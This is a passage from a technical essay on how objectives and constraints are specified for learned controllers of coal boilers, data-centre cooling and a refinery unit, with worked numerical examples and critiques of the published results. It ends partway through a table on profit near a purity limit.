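$$r_t=\alpha\,\text{Effi}_t+(1-\alpha)\,\text{Emi}_t$$

Here $\text{Effi}$ is the combustion efficiency, $\text{Emi}$ is the reduction in NOx, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets their relative weight. The conference version of *DeepThermal* uses $\alpha = 0.8$.

The table shows how the best air setting for a hypothetical boiler changes with the weight. The setting is the share of oxygen left in the flue gas, and the efficiency is what remains after the two losses. The boiler scores one efficiency point for each 0.1 percentage points of efficiency above 92%, and one emissions point for each 10 mg per cubic metre of NOx below 320 mg per cubic metre.

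| Oxygen left | Heat lost up the stack | Lost as unburnt fuel | Efficiency | NOx | Reward, α = 0.8 | Reward, α = 0.5 | Reward, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.0% | 2.4% | 92.6% | 200 mg | 7.2 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| 3% | 5.4% | 1.3% | 93.3% | 240 mg | 12.0 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 4% | 5.8% | 0.7% | 93.5% | 280 mg | 12.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 0.5% | 93.3% | 320 mg | 10.4 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

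The controller leaves 4% oxygen when the weight is 0.8, 3% when it is 0.5, and 2% when it is 0.3.

The oxygen level selected depends on the units of the two terms as well as the weight. If an emissions point stood for 1 mg of NOx instead of 10 mg, a weight of 0.8 would select 2% oxygen. In the table, that weight makes one percentage point of efficiency worth 400 mg of NOx, which does not mean that efficiency is four times as important as clean air. Zhan and colleagues give no units for either term in their preprint, so an outsider cannot work out how much NOx a percentage point of efficiency was worth in the real boilers.

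The developers write that the relative weight of efficiency and emissions can be adjusted to "the need of the power plant", which leaves the decision to them and the plant, which pays for both the coal and the ammonia. People who live downwind have a say only through the legal limit on emissions. An engineer could make the choice more transparent by deriving the weight from the prices of coal and ammonia and treating the legal limit as a constraint.

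Zhan and colleagues do not include carbon monoxide in the reward or mention a limit on it. The limits they mention are on load, internal pressure and temperature. A full calculation of efficiency would count carbon monoxide because it is unburnt fuel. But if the software estimated efficiency only from the three indicators they report (carbon in the ash, oxygen in the flue gas and the temperature of that gas), a controller could improve its score by cutting the air, with no penalty for the extra carbon monoxide.

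Too little air near the furnace walls can also corrode them. Engineers take corrosion seriously; a patent for reducing it is listed in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *关于拟提名2025年度天津市科学技术奖项目的公示* (2025), an award notice for a different boiler control system. Corrosion takes months to show, so a controller could do well in a short test while shortening the boiler's life.

### Safety limits as a running total

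DeepThermal handles safety limits separately from the reward. Each violation has a cost, and experts chose how heavily each kind should count. Training then looks for the policy with the highest reward whose expected total cost stays below a threshold $l$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_i w_i\,c_i(s_t,a_t)\right]\le l$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost of breaking limit $i$ and $w_i$ is the experts' weight for it. Adding the costs together lets the controller trade one limit against another. For example, operators keep furnace pressure slightly below room pressure so that air leaks in instead of hot gas leaking out. Suppose a pressure violation costs 5, a steam temperature violation costs 1, and the threshold is 10. Ignoring the discount, two pressure violations are as acceptable as ten temperature violations, and the controller will choose whichever mixture gives more reward. A separate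 threshold for each limit would prevent this.

To enforce the threshold, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward and adjusts its size during training. If $\hat C$ is the predicted total cost and $\eta$ a step size, the penalty rate $\lambda$ changes by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat C-l)\}$$

With a threshold of 10 and a step size of 0.1, a predicted cost of 14 raises the penalty rate by 0.4. If the cost later falls to 8, the rate drops by 0.2. The engineers therefore do not have to guess how large a penalty will keep the controller within the threshold, a difficulty that discouraged Luo and colleagues from using penalties. But someone still has to choose the threshold and the weights inside the total.

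As in any constrained Markov decision process, the limit holds only on average. Zhan and colleagues list strict satisfaction of constraints as an open problem. They give details of only one constraint test, in which a simulated running robot stayed below a cap on the force in its joints at all three cap levels they tried. For the boilers, they say only that operation was safe.

### Learning from the logs

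Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller only on recorded plant data. Zhan and colleagues chose it because trial and error on a boiler could be disastrous and nobody could build an accurate physical simulator of one. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* proposes trying offline training next at the factory where the simulator-trained controller had produced disappointing results.

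For each boiler, the developers used one or two years of data, with one record every 20 to 30 seconds, for a total of one to two million records. They left out older data because equipment behaves differently as it wears. At Nanning, in southern China, they started with more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. They merged sensors that measured much the same thing and controls that did much the same thing, which typically left 100 to 170 readings and 30 to 50 actions.

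They then trained a neural network to predict the next readings from the current readings and actions. It models grinding, burning and steam production in that order, so a change in the mills affects the predicted fire and then the predicted steam. This builds in some of the plant's structure, which the network would otherwise have to learn from the data.

The published accuracy figures for this simulator contain a mistake. Both versions of the work report a root-mean-square error smaller than the mean absolute error, which is impossible for the same predictions. The figures would make sense if the developers had forgotten to take the square root. Even if the error on the logs is low, the network may predict the effects of new actions poorly, as Luo and colleagues found with their early model.

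The developers did not fully trust the simulator either. When it predicts the result of an action, the software repeats the prediction with small random changes to the inputs. If the answers vary too much, it discards the prediction. A second network estimates how common that combination of readings and actions is in the logs. Predictions for common combinations keep their full reward, but rare ones receive a reduced reward:

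$$\hat r_{\text{new}}=\frac{\hat r}{1+\max\{0,\;\kappa(l_p-p)\}}$$

Here $p$ measures how common the combination is, $l_p$ is the cutoff below which it counts as rare, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the reward is reduced. If $\kappa$ is 5 and the combination is 0.1 below the cutoff, a reward of 12 becomes $12/1.5=8$. The formula works only if rewards are positive, as Zhan and colleagues assume. Dividing a reward of −12 by 1.5 would raise it to −8 and make the unfamiliar action more attractive.

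The policy then trains on a mixture of real and simulated records. Two networks estimate the long-term reward of each action, and the software uses the lower estimate as another guard against optimism. It does not do this for safety costs, because the lower estimate could make an action look safer than it is.

### How likely is a new strategy?

An offline controller can still do better than any operator in its records. If one shift sets the mills well and another sets the air well, a controller that learns the effect of each could combine the two, even if no shift ever did. Zhan and colleagues say they wanted the simulator to take the controller beyond the operators' "stereotyped" ways of working.

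The reduced reward makes this less likely. In the example above, the unfamiliar action's predicted reward would have to be more than 1.5 times that of a familiar one before the controller preferred it. The rarity check also covers the whole combination of readings and actions, so a new combination of familiar settings may still count as rare.

The size of this effect depends on where the reward scale starts. If efficiency enters the reward as a plain percentage, dividing a reward of 93 by 1.01 would lower it by about 1%, to 92.1. That loss of 0.9 points is larger than the largest efficiency gain in any of the plant tests. If the scale started at 90%, the same division would lower the reward by only 0.03 points. The preprint does not give the scale or the cutoffs for the boilers.

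In tests on the simulated running robot, looser cutoffs, which let the controller use more of the simulator's predictions, improved performance when the training data was varied but worsened it when the data came from a single, partly trained policy. Operators who follow the same habits every day probably produce data more like the second kind, which would favour stricter cutoffs.

DeepThermal can recommend a wider range of actions over time, because its developers designed it to be retrained on new records every few months. An unusual action stops being rare in those records only if operators follow the recommendation often enough. BCOOLER could try uncertain actions itself, so it did not depend on operators in this way.

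The way developers score a controller can also discourage new strategies. Pu, Wu and colleagues trained another boiler controller on operating records and report in *A Data-driven Multi-Step Temporal Difference Pretraining Framework of Deep Q-Network* that it agreed with experts' actions 83.4% of the time. That is reassuring about ordinary behaviour, but the measure counts any action that differs from the expert's as an error, even if it is better.

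### Six short tests at two plants

Zhan and colleagues published results for six tests, three at Nanning and three at Langfang, near Beijing. They kept the boiler at one load during each test while an operator followed DeepThermal's recommendations by hand. Most tests took 60 to 90 minutes, and the longest took about two hours. Efficiency gains are in percentage points, relative to the start of the test.

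| Plant | Load | Largest gain in efficiency | Other reported changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 0.52 | NOx fairly steady |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 0.31 | NOx fairly steady |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 0.48 | NOx fairly steady |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 0.65 | NOx fell from 128 to 119 mg, exhaust gas from 136.7 to 128.1 °C |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 0.56 | NOx fairly steady, exhaust gas up to 9.8 °C cooler |
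| Langfang | 300 MW | 0.51 | Carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38% |

Reporting the largest gain makes the results look better than an average would. If readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the highest of 60 independent readings will typically be about 0.23 points above the average even if nothing has improved. Successive readings from a boiler are not fully independent, so the real bias may be smaller. An average over the last half hour would have avoided most of this bias.

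The drop in exhaust temperature supports a real gain in at least one test. Burning a kilogram of typical coal releases about 25 MJ and produces about 11 kg of flue gas, which takes roughly 11.5 kJ to heat by one degree. Each degree of cooling saves about 0.046% of the coal's energy. In the 200 MW test, a fall of 8.6 °C would account for about 0.4 points of the 0.65-point gain.

If ash makes up a fifth of the coal, the drop in ash carbon at 300 MW would raise efficiency by only about 0.05 points. Most of the reported 0.51-point gain must have come from sending less heat up the stack, unless the efficiency estimate was wrong.

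But the tests do not establish that DeepThermal caused these changes, because they included no comparison with an operator working without it. An operator who spends an hour carefully adjusting a boiler may improve it even without advice. Cleaning soot off the heating surfaces also cools the exhaust gas, and Zhan and colleagues do not say whether any cleaning took place. A fairer test would have alternated hours with and without advice, much as the chiller trials alternated days.

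In all three Nanning tests, the oxygen in the flue gas, the exhaust temperature and the carbon in the ash fell. Cutting the air alone should have left more carbon in the ash. The new settings may have distributed the air better between the openings, so that the boiler needed less of it. Finer coal powder could have had a similar effect.

The operators probably knew which settings had changed, because their screens showed the current and recommended value of each one and highlighted large differences in red and medium ones in yellow. However, Zhan and colleagues do not list the recommendations, report that anyone found them surprising, or say which ones departed from the operators' habits. DeepThermal is therefore useful evidence about how to write an objective, but it documents no unexpected strategy.

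### Claims and results since the tests

JD announced in *JD iCity to Digitalize One More Thermal Power Plant with AI* (Yang, 2020) that it had won a contract at Langfang on 14 December 2020, five months after the tests there, and said that the system would reduce plant workers' "reliance on high-level experts". Ding (2020), in *Can JD.com’s AI Make Chinese Cities ‘Smarter’ and Reduce Pollution?*, repeated this claim from a company statement. But a plant that replaced its most experienced operators would lose the people best able to recognise a bad recommendation.

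The company's environmental claims also need correcting. *JDD Leaders Series* (Liu, 2020), a profile on JD's corporate blog, gives the annual saving for a 600 MW unit as 3,600 tons of coal and nearly 90,000 tons of carbon dioxide. Even pure carbon produces only 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide per ton, so that much coal could produce at most about 13,200 tons. The preprint's emissions figure is too low, at only hundreds of tons for 4,000 tons of coal saved. The coal figures are plausible. Raising efficiency from 93% to 93.5% saves about 0.54% of the fuel, and a 600 MW unit running at half its capacity burns roughly 740,000 tons of coal a year, so it would save about 4,000 tons.

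It is unclear whether the boilers kept these gains for a year. Zhan and colleagues say the system passed acceptance checks by industry experts at all four plants, but they give test figures for only two. Three years later, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) still relied on the original Nanning results. No newer measurements from the four plants seem to be public.

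Other methods have produced similar gains. *Domain Consistent Industrial Decarbonisation of Global Coal Power Plants* (Ashraf, 2025) used machine learning and constrained optimisation, without RL, at a 660 MW plant and reports an average improvement of 0.64% in thermal efficiency. Shanghai Jiao Tong University claims more than 0.5% for a boiler in Tianjin in its award notice. The results can't be ranked because the equipment and measurements differ, but a gain of half a percent alone does not show that a boiler needs reinforcement learning. Zhan later worked on offline RL for data halls, where the controller ran the cooling units directly, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

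## Air cooling in data halls

In 2024, Zhan's data-hall controller set the fans and water valves in two server rooms that host a large video-sharing website, in a commercial data centre in China. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives the controller's reward and most of its test results. In 2021, Meta began using a different learned controller to set the airflow into some of its halls. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes Meta's controller in less detail but covers a longer period of operation.

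In the Chinese rooms, air-cooling units blow air over coils carrying chilled water from elsewhere on the site. The cooled air enters the cold aisle in front of the racks, passes through the servers and leaves through the hot aisle behind them. Most of Meta's older halls use outdoor air instead. A wall of fans pushes it through the building, and a fine mist cools it by evaporation on hot days or humidifies it on dry ones.

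### Less air and hotter servers

In both designs, the air has to carry away the servers' heat. If $Q$ is that heat in kilowatts and $V$ is the airflow in cubic metres per second, then

$$Q\approx 1.2\,V\,(T_{\text{hot}}-T_{\text{cold}})$$

Even a small cut in airflow can save a worthwhile amount of fan power. A room with 600 kW of servers needs 50 cubic metres of air per second if the air warms by 10 °C on its way through. At 45 cubic metres per second, the air warms by 11.1 °C, and the fans ideally need 27% less power because their power varies with the cube of the airflow.

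Servers have their own fans. If they draw more air than the room supplies, air from the hot aisle leaks back to make up the difference. Suppose the room supplies 10% less air than the servers draw, at 22 °C, and the hot aisle is at 33 °C. The air entering the servers then averages about 23 °C, but if a server at the end of a row draws half its air from the hot aisle, its intake air is at 27.5 °C, a hot spot that the average would not show.

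### Weights taken from the plant's own records

Every five minutes, the Chinese controller set a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit under its control, up to 22 commands in a room with 11 units. Its reward was

$$r=r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n\ln\!\left(1+e^{T_n-25}\right)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m\ln\!\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right)$$

Here $f_m$ and $o_m$ are the fan speed and valve opening of unit $m$, $T_n$ is the temperature at cold-aisle sensor $n$, and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$. The researchers do not publish $\rho_L$, the limit for $L_m$. The constant $r_0$ only keeps the reward positive. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, so delaying a reward by just under six hours halves its weight.

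The researchers set each $\beta$ to one divided by the average of its term in the plant's records, which makes every weighted term average 1. The plant's past operation therefore determined how many kilowatts a degree was worth, and nobody had to choose a figure. A room that operators overcooled in the past gets a much heavier penalty for warmth. If every sensor had always read 23 °C, a rise to 25 °C would increase the weighted temperature penalty from 1 to about 5.5. If they had always read 21 °C, the penalty at 25 °C would be about 38.

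The same rule treats the valves as if they used as much energy, on average, as the fans. This probably overstates the valves' effect, since the researchers write that opening a valve wider only marginally increases energy use on the water side. Overstating it is safer than understating it, because it discourages the controller from saving fan power by shifting work to the pumps and chillers.

The 25 °C limit is a penalty in this reward, not a constraint. If temperatures enter the formula in degrees Celsius, the penalty before weighting is 0.13 for a sensor at 23 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 2.13 at 27 °C. The controller therefore benefits from keeping a margin below the limit, which it would not under a plain constraint. But cool sensors can offset a hot one. Ten sensors at 24 °C give a total penalty of 3.13, whereas nine at 22 °C and one at 27 °C give 2.56. The room with the hot spot thus receives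 a higher reward than the room where every reading is within the limit.

The 25 °C limit may also have had little effect on the reward. The researchers rescale temperatures before training, so that 1 °C becomes 0 and 40 °C becomes 1, but do not say whether the reward uses the original or rescaled values. If it uses the rescaled values, the penalty would increase almost linearly with temperature, no more sharply above the limit than below it.

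The researchers tested how sensitive the controller was to the temperature weight by multiplying the weight by 5 and by 10 in a small test room with 22 servers. None of the versions overheated the room, and their energy use was similar, so the researchers concluded that the reward needed little tuning. However, each version ran for only six hours at each server load, and at high load the version with the heaviest temperature penalty used the least energy. A heavier penalty should increase energy use, so random variation between runs was probably larger than any effect of the weight.

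The researchers acknowledge that penalties complicate reward design and may not keep the room safe under some special conditions. They plan to try a method that treats the limits as constraints.

### Slower fans and wider valves

The controller tended to run the fans slower and open the cold-water valves slightly wider than the PID loops that had run the units before. This raises the reward overall. Around typical settings, slowing every fan by 10% adds about 0.27 points, while opening every valve 10% wider subtracts about 0.10.

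More cold water in the coil makes the air leaving it colder, so less air can carry the same heat. In the 600 kW room, if airflow falls by 10%, the supply air must be about 1 °C colder to keep the hot aisle at the same temperature. The researchers compared two 48-hour periods with similar server loads, one under each controller. The cold aisle was slightly cooler under the learned controller, even though the air units used less energy. If the controller had saved energy just by cooling the servers less, the cold aisle should have been warmer.

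The learned controller also varied fan speeds that the PID loops left almost constant for long periods. In one episode, the load on one rack dropped sharply and then rose again. A unit under the learned controller adjusted its fan speed, while one under PID control did not. Running the units unevenly normally wastes power, because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. Two fans at 60% speed use $2\times0.6^3=0.43$ of one fan's full power, while one at 40% and one at 80% move the same amount of air and use 0.58. But if one side of the room needs 80% and both fans run at that speed, they use 1.02. Uneven running saves power only when the heat is uneven too, and that requires knowing which unit cools which racks.

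Hot-aisle temperatures also became more uniform. They had clustered around 29 °C and 31.5 °C under PID control, but clustered around 30 °C under the learned controller. The researchers attribute part of the energy saving to this steadier control, because the PID loops often overshot. Those loops may have been poorly tuned, since their temperature setpoints had rarely been adjusted. Careful retuning might have saved some of the same energy without a learned controller.

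The researchers do not report that any of this surprised the operators. An engineer who knows the cube law could have suggested running the fans slower and opening the valves wider, but adjusting both on 11 interacting units every five minutes would be a lot of work for a person.

### A saving of 14% to 21%, but of what?

The main measure was the energy the air units used as a percentage of the energy the servers used. These are the results from 2024:

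| Controller | Period | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 6 May, 7.5 hours | 4.32% | 6.04% |
| Learned, 4 units | 8 May, 7.5 hours | 3.68% | 5.18% |
| Learned, 4 units | 9 May, 7.5 hours | 3.63% | 5.19% |
| Learned, 6 units | 23 to 29 September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Learned, all units | 24 hours in November (A), 55 hours from 30 October (B) | 3.40% | 4.85% |

The researchers report energy savings of 14% to 21% in "the DC cooling system", but these figures exclude the chillers, water pumps and cooling towers. With all units under its control, the learned controller saved 0.9 kWh in Room A and 1.2 kWh in Room B for every 100 kWh the servers used. The researchers say cooling typically uses 30% to 40% of a data centre's electricity. If it used 30% here and the servers used the rest, the controller saved between 2% and 3% of all cooling energy.

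The highest figure, a 21% saving in Room A, also has a weak baseline. It matches a comparison between a day in November and seven and a half hours in May. The chilled water may have been colder in November, which would have reduced the airflow the room needed, although outdoor weather affects a sealed server room less than a shopping centre. The tests in early May are more convincing because they compared the same hours of the day within the same week. They showed savings of 14% to 18%.

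A longer comparison gave a similar result. The learned controller ran four of Room B's units for 14 days from 17 June, and the PID loops ran them for the next 14. When the researchers sorted the hours by server load, the learned controller used less energy at every load, with the largest advantage at high loads. Alternating the controllers from day to day, as in the chiller trials, would have accounted better for changes in the water supply.

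Opening the valves wider could have increased energy use elsewhere. The researchers checked this when the controller took over all the units in each room, and found that the speed of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water hardly changed. They did not report the chillers' power. If the same pumps also serve other rooms, the effect of one room on them might be too small to notice.

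Still, only a large increase in pumping would cancel the saving from slower fans. If a room's fans use 30 kW and its share of the pumps' power is 8 kW, slowing the fans by 10% saves about 8 kW, while pumping 5% more water takes only about 1.3 kW extra.

The researchers report no violations of the 25 °C limit in more than 2,000 hours of operation. In the small test room, where they set a stricter limit of 22 °C, two of the other learning methods they tried kept energy use down but let the cold aisle overheat, so energy results there need to be read together with temperatures.

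### Meta's single setting

Meta's controller changes only the airflow setpoint. The building management system, which was the baseline controller, still controls the air's temperature and humidity. It used to calculate the airflow too, with a simple formula based on the server load, the cold-aisle temperature and the pressure difference between the aisles.

The air supply must stay between 18 °C and 30 °C, with relative humidity between 13% and 80%. The controller must also either limit how much the air warms in the cold aisle or keep the pressure there higher than in the hot aisle, which stops hot air from leaking back. Meta says the reward measures energy or water efficiency but publishes no formula or weights. It also does not say whether these limits are constraints or penalties.

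To train the controller, the software starts from recorded conditions and tries different airflows in a simulator. It keeps the airflows with the best predicted reward and trains the policy to reproduce them. Meta does not publish the horizon, but it mentions only the next predicted state in its description, which suggests that the horizon is short.

Meta reports that, over a pilot of about two years in one data centre region, the supply fans used 20% less energy and the site used 4% less water on average. By the cube law, a 20% cut in fan energy requires only about 7% less air. If airflow had fallen by the same proportion at all times, water use should also have fallen by about 7%. It fell by only 4%, so the controller may have cut airflow less in the hot or dry hours when the site uses water. Meta reports that the airflow savings varied with supply air temperature, but gives no physical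 explanation.

It is unclear how Meta calculated the savings. Meta shows one week in which the controller's airflow was below what the old formula would have set at the same moment. If the savings came from such a comparison, they may be too high. Less air can make the cold aisle warmer and lower its pressure, and the old formula responds to both, so it might have set a higher airflow than if it had been running the hall all along.

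Meta reports that temperatures stayed within their limits, and shows the average and maximum temperatures in the cold aisle. The maximum is more useful for detecting hot spots, but it covers only places with sensors.

### What happens to water when only electricity counts

Meta's controller sets only the airflow, so energy and water savings go together. At a given temperature and humidity, moving less air means treating less of it. The two goals would conflict if the controller could also choose the temperature, because evaporating more water makes the air colder, and colder air lets the fans slow down.

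The table shows a hypothetical hall with 1,000 kW of servers on a dry day at 28 °C. Air leaves the servers at 38 °C, and the fans need 40 kW to cool the hall without water. The last three columns give the score in kilowatts, where lower is better, under different penalties for water use.

| Air supplied at | Fan power | Water per hour | Electricity only | Plus 5 kWh per 100 litres | Plus 10 kWh per 100 litres |
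|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 °C | 40 kW | 0 litres | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 24 °C | 15 kW | 420 litres | 15 | 36 | 57 |
| 20 °C | 7 kW | 650 litres | 7 | 40 | 72 |

A controller scored only on electricity chooses an air temperature of 20 °C and evaporates 650 litres of water an hour. With a moderate charge on water, it chooses 24 °C, and with a higher charge it uses no water. Lowering the air temperature from 24 °C to 20 °C saves 8 kW but takes another 230 litres an hour, which might be acceptable in a rainy region but not worthwhile in a desert. An energy meter does not measure this difference, so someone has to put a value on the water or limit its use. Amazon, for example, reports that it cools its data centres with air for most of the year and uses water only on the hottest days.

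The limits set on a controller can matter more than the controller itself. According to Data Center Catalog's *Meta Running Server Rooms at 90 Degrees to Slash Water Impact*, Meta ran half of a New Mexico data centre at 13% humidity in 2020, below its usual minimum of about 20%, and cut water use by about 40%. Static electricity, the main worry with dry air, stayed within its target range. Results from different sites are not strictly comparable, but this saving was about ten times the 4% in the later pilot. An optimiser working under the old humidity limit could not have found this saving, which required people to test drier air and decide that the limit was too strict.

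### Checking a controller against a simulator or against records

The Chinese team trained its controller on operating records before using it in a live hall, arguing that simulators take a lot of work to calibrate and still differ from the real room. Meta argued that such records contain too few extreme conditions, so it trained its controller in a simulator built from heat-flow equations and the details of each building.

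Meta (2022) tested the simulator on the February 2021 winter storm in Texas, when the outdoor temperature fell to −2 °F (−19 °C). Engineers gave it the starting conditions, the weather and 15 days of server loads and setpoints. Its predictions of the supply air temperature were off by 0.5 °F (0.3 °C) on average. On 24 random dates from the same year, the average error was 1.3 °F (0.7 °C).

This is good evidence that the simulator can handle unusual weather, but weaker evidence that it can predict hot spots. The building's control system holds the supply air close to a known setpoint, so even a forecast that simply repeated the setpoint might have done fairly well. To train the controller, the simulator must also predict how much warmer the cold aisle gets when the airflow drops, and Meta publishes no error for that prediction. The simulator treats a room or a row of racks as a unit. More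 detailed simulations can model airflow around individual racks, but they run too slowly for training.

The Chinese team had 15 to 20 months of records from each room, with 140,000 to 180,000 samples. Most samples were alike because the PID loops controlled the units as a group and their setpoints seldom changed. If all the units speed up together, the records cannot show the effect of any single unit, just as the chiller team could not isolate the effect of its pumps.

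The researchers compensated by giving their model a map of which sensors and units were near each other. They also trained a second model to run backwards and penalised the pair if the backward step did not undo the forward one, a constraint they call time-reversal symmetry. Because heat does not flow backwards by itself, this constraint is better understood as a consistency check on the learned model than as a law of cooling. Removing it made the energy savings in the test room much smaller.

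As with DeepThermal, training discouraged unfamiliar actions, here by penalising any difference from the recorded ones. The researchers found that giving predicted reward more weight relative to this penalty could save more energy.

Before the controller went live, the researchers inspected its proposed commands without carrying them out. The data centre then let it run only four cooling units in each room, while PID loops ran the rest and could compensate for some of its mistakes. The controller was later given six units per room, and finally all of them. This gradual rollout tested it only under the conditions that happened to occur, whereas a simulator would have let the researchers test a failed fan or a heatwave beforehand.

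In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose combining the two approaches in a simulator that updates itself from live sensor readings. The simulator tests each proposed action before the plant carries it out, and an expert can also review the action. In case studies on a real data centre's cooling system, they report energy savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control. But the controllers also train in this simulator, so if it underestimates a hot spot, a controller may learn to exploit the error, and the test will then approve the resulting actions.

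### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Evidence from working sites has not kept up with the algorithms, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026). Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has extended the approach to its other air-cooled data centres, but gives only the savings already reported for the pilot. Most of Meta's newest AI halls use liquid cooling, which circulates water and glycol through the servers.

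The data centre company Equinix describes a simple objective for its controller in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026). The software makes small changes to air temperature and humidity and learns to repeat those that reduce energy use. A separate program blocks any command that would take the site outside its operating limits and signals the controller to avoid similar commands in future.

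This kind of specification could waste water at a site with evaporative cooling. Benitez does not mention a penalty or limit on water use, or say how the sites cool their air. He reports that the Frankfurt site saves 900 MWh a year, an average of about 103 kW, and that PUE at the Singapore site improved by 10%. He does not describe how Equinix separated the controller's effect from the effects of other changes. The company also spent $36 million replacing equipment at 79 sites, and Benitez does not say whether these two were among them.

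Liquid cooling can require a different objective. Phaidra (2026), which sells learned cooling controllers, describes one meant to prevent sudden temperature rises when thousands of AI chips start work together. It reads the racks' power use and adjusts the cooling before the liquid warms up. Phaidra claims that temperatures overshot their targets by 75% to 80% less than with well-tuned PID loops. Those loops responded only after the liquid's temperature changed, so some of the improvement may have come from using power readings, which give earlier warning. A conventional controller could have used the same readings, but Phaidra reports no such comparison.

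## Throughput, product quality and comfort combined in one score

A cooling controller mostly minimises energy use, but a chemical plant's controller also has to compare the value of an extra tonne of product with that of the extra steam needed to make it. Money is the obvious common unit. The oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks used it for a learned controller at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery, near Tokyo, where a unit extracts butadiene from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons. Both the plant and the controller are different from those at Yokkaichi.

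### Production and energy converted into money

ENEOS and Preferred Networks set out what they wanted in an entry for the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, whose guideline Yokogawa and JSR also used. The entry has four requirements:

| Type | Requirement on the whole system | Requirement on the learned part |
|---|---|---|
| Risk avoidance | Never exceed the equipment's design limits | Keep commands within the safe range |
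| Risk avoidance | Show whether the plant is in conditions the AI was trained on | Rarely mistake unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones |
| Performance | Give operators as few alarms as possible to deal with | Bring alarms caused by disturbances close to zero |
| Performance | Balance production and energy use in steady conditions | Keep a combined indicator, in money, above a set level |

The last row combines two goals into one number, but the entry doesn't give the prices or the level, or define "production efficiency". If it means tonnes per hour, processing more feed raises the score. If it means the share of the butadiene in the feed that ends up as product, processing the feed more slowly may raise the score by recovering more butadiene.

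The other rows need care too. A controller can achieve the same reduction in alarms by keeping the plant steady, which is what the companies want, or by holding a temperature just inside the alarm threshold for hours. The requirement on unfamiliar conditions only rules out mistaking them for familiar ones. Software could meet it by displaying its warning, "this is an unknown field", all day, but operators would soon ignore it. The companies would also need a limit on false warnings, which the entry does not mention.

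The monetary indicator does not include product quality. In the case studies that METI collected, ENEOS separates stabilising control from optimising control. Stabilising control keeps the equipment within its limits and the product within its specification during disturbances. Optimising control then aims to match or beat experienced operators on production and energy. The controller therefore treats quality as a limit and uses the monetary indicator to choose among the settings that satisfy it.

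The council's entry lists the learning method as supervised regression, so the controller is not an example of reinforcement learning (RL). Supervised learning trains a model on records that already contain the right answer. Here the model learns from past process data to predict later product properties and flow rates. Software then calculates the operating values that should give the best result, though the entry does not describe the calculation. The objective still matters as much as in RL.

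### From two days to regular operation

The first trial may not have used the monetary objective. ENEOS (2021) reported that the system ran the butadiene unit for two days, monitoring 25 important readings and adjusting 12 valves. It had learned from operating records and simulator data, and it kept the unit stable when conditions such as the amount of feed changed. The company listed an AI model for efficient production and energy saving among its future plans.

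The controller has run the unit continuously since January 2023, according to ENEOS (2023). By then it used 363 sensors for its predictions, monitored 13 readings and moved 9 valves. The company does not explain why the numbers of readings and valves fell. The engineers may have found some of them unnecessary, or they may have returned some valves to ordinary control loops.

Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World’s First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) reports that the companies put a larger unit at the same refinery under AI control in January 2024. This unit distils crude oil, and its controller manages 24 readings and monitors as many as 930 sensors. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an undated company page, describes both units as in regular operation.

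ENEOS claims that the AI runs the butadiene unit more economically and efficiently than people did, but publishes no figures. The improvement could have come from more product, less steam or a thinner safety margin on purity. Two years of continuous operation would be good evidence that the controller is useful, but would not show where the improvement came from. ENEOS and Preferred Networks also plan to sell the system to other companies, which gives them a reason to describe it favourably.

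In a Japanese release published a week before the English one, ENEOS (2023) says that one source of profit is the AI's ability to hold an important product property close to its target, which makes it possible to run closer to the limit. The company doesn't describe this as a surprise, and engineers have long used better control in this way. But a more precise controller may therefore leave the average product slightly worse.

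### Why money favours the limit

Consider an invented unit that earns $200 on each tonne of product, after paying for the raw material but before paying for steam. Steam costs $30 a tonne, and the customer accepts up to 0.50% of impurities. Purer product takes more steam. If $z$ is the impurity in per cent, each tonne of product needs

$$s(z)=1+\frac{0.2}{z}$$

tonnes of steam. The boiler can supply 16.8 tonnes of steam an hour, which limits the output to $F(z)=16.8/s(z)$. The hourly profit is then

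$$J(z)=F(z)\,\big[\,200-30\,s(z)-c\,P(z)\,\big]$$

where $P(z)$ is the share of the product that turns out off-spec and $c$ is what the company loses on each off-spec tonne.

A controller that ignores off-spec product will aim for exactly 0.50%. Compared with a target of 0.30%, this saves $8 of steam per tonne. It also frees enough steam to raise output from 10.1 to 12 tonnes an hour, which is worth much more than the saving. Extra purity earns nothing, so the controller runs at both maximum output and the purity limit.

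But real impurity does not stay exactly on target, because the feed and the weather change and the analyser that measures the product is slightly wrong. Suppose the true impurity is normally distributed around the target. With a target of 0.50%, half the product fails. The table gives the profit per hour for different amounts of scatter (one standard deviation) and different losses per off-spec tonne.

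| Target impurity | Output per hour | Profit if nothing fails | Share off-spec, scatter 0.05 | Profit, scatter 0.05, loss $300 | Profit, scatter 0.02, loss $300 | Profit, scatter 0.05, loss $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30% | 10.1 t | $1,512 | under 0.01% | $1,512 | $1,512 | $1,511 |
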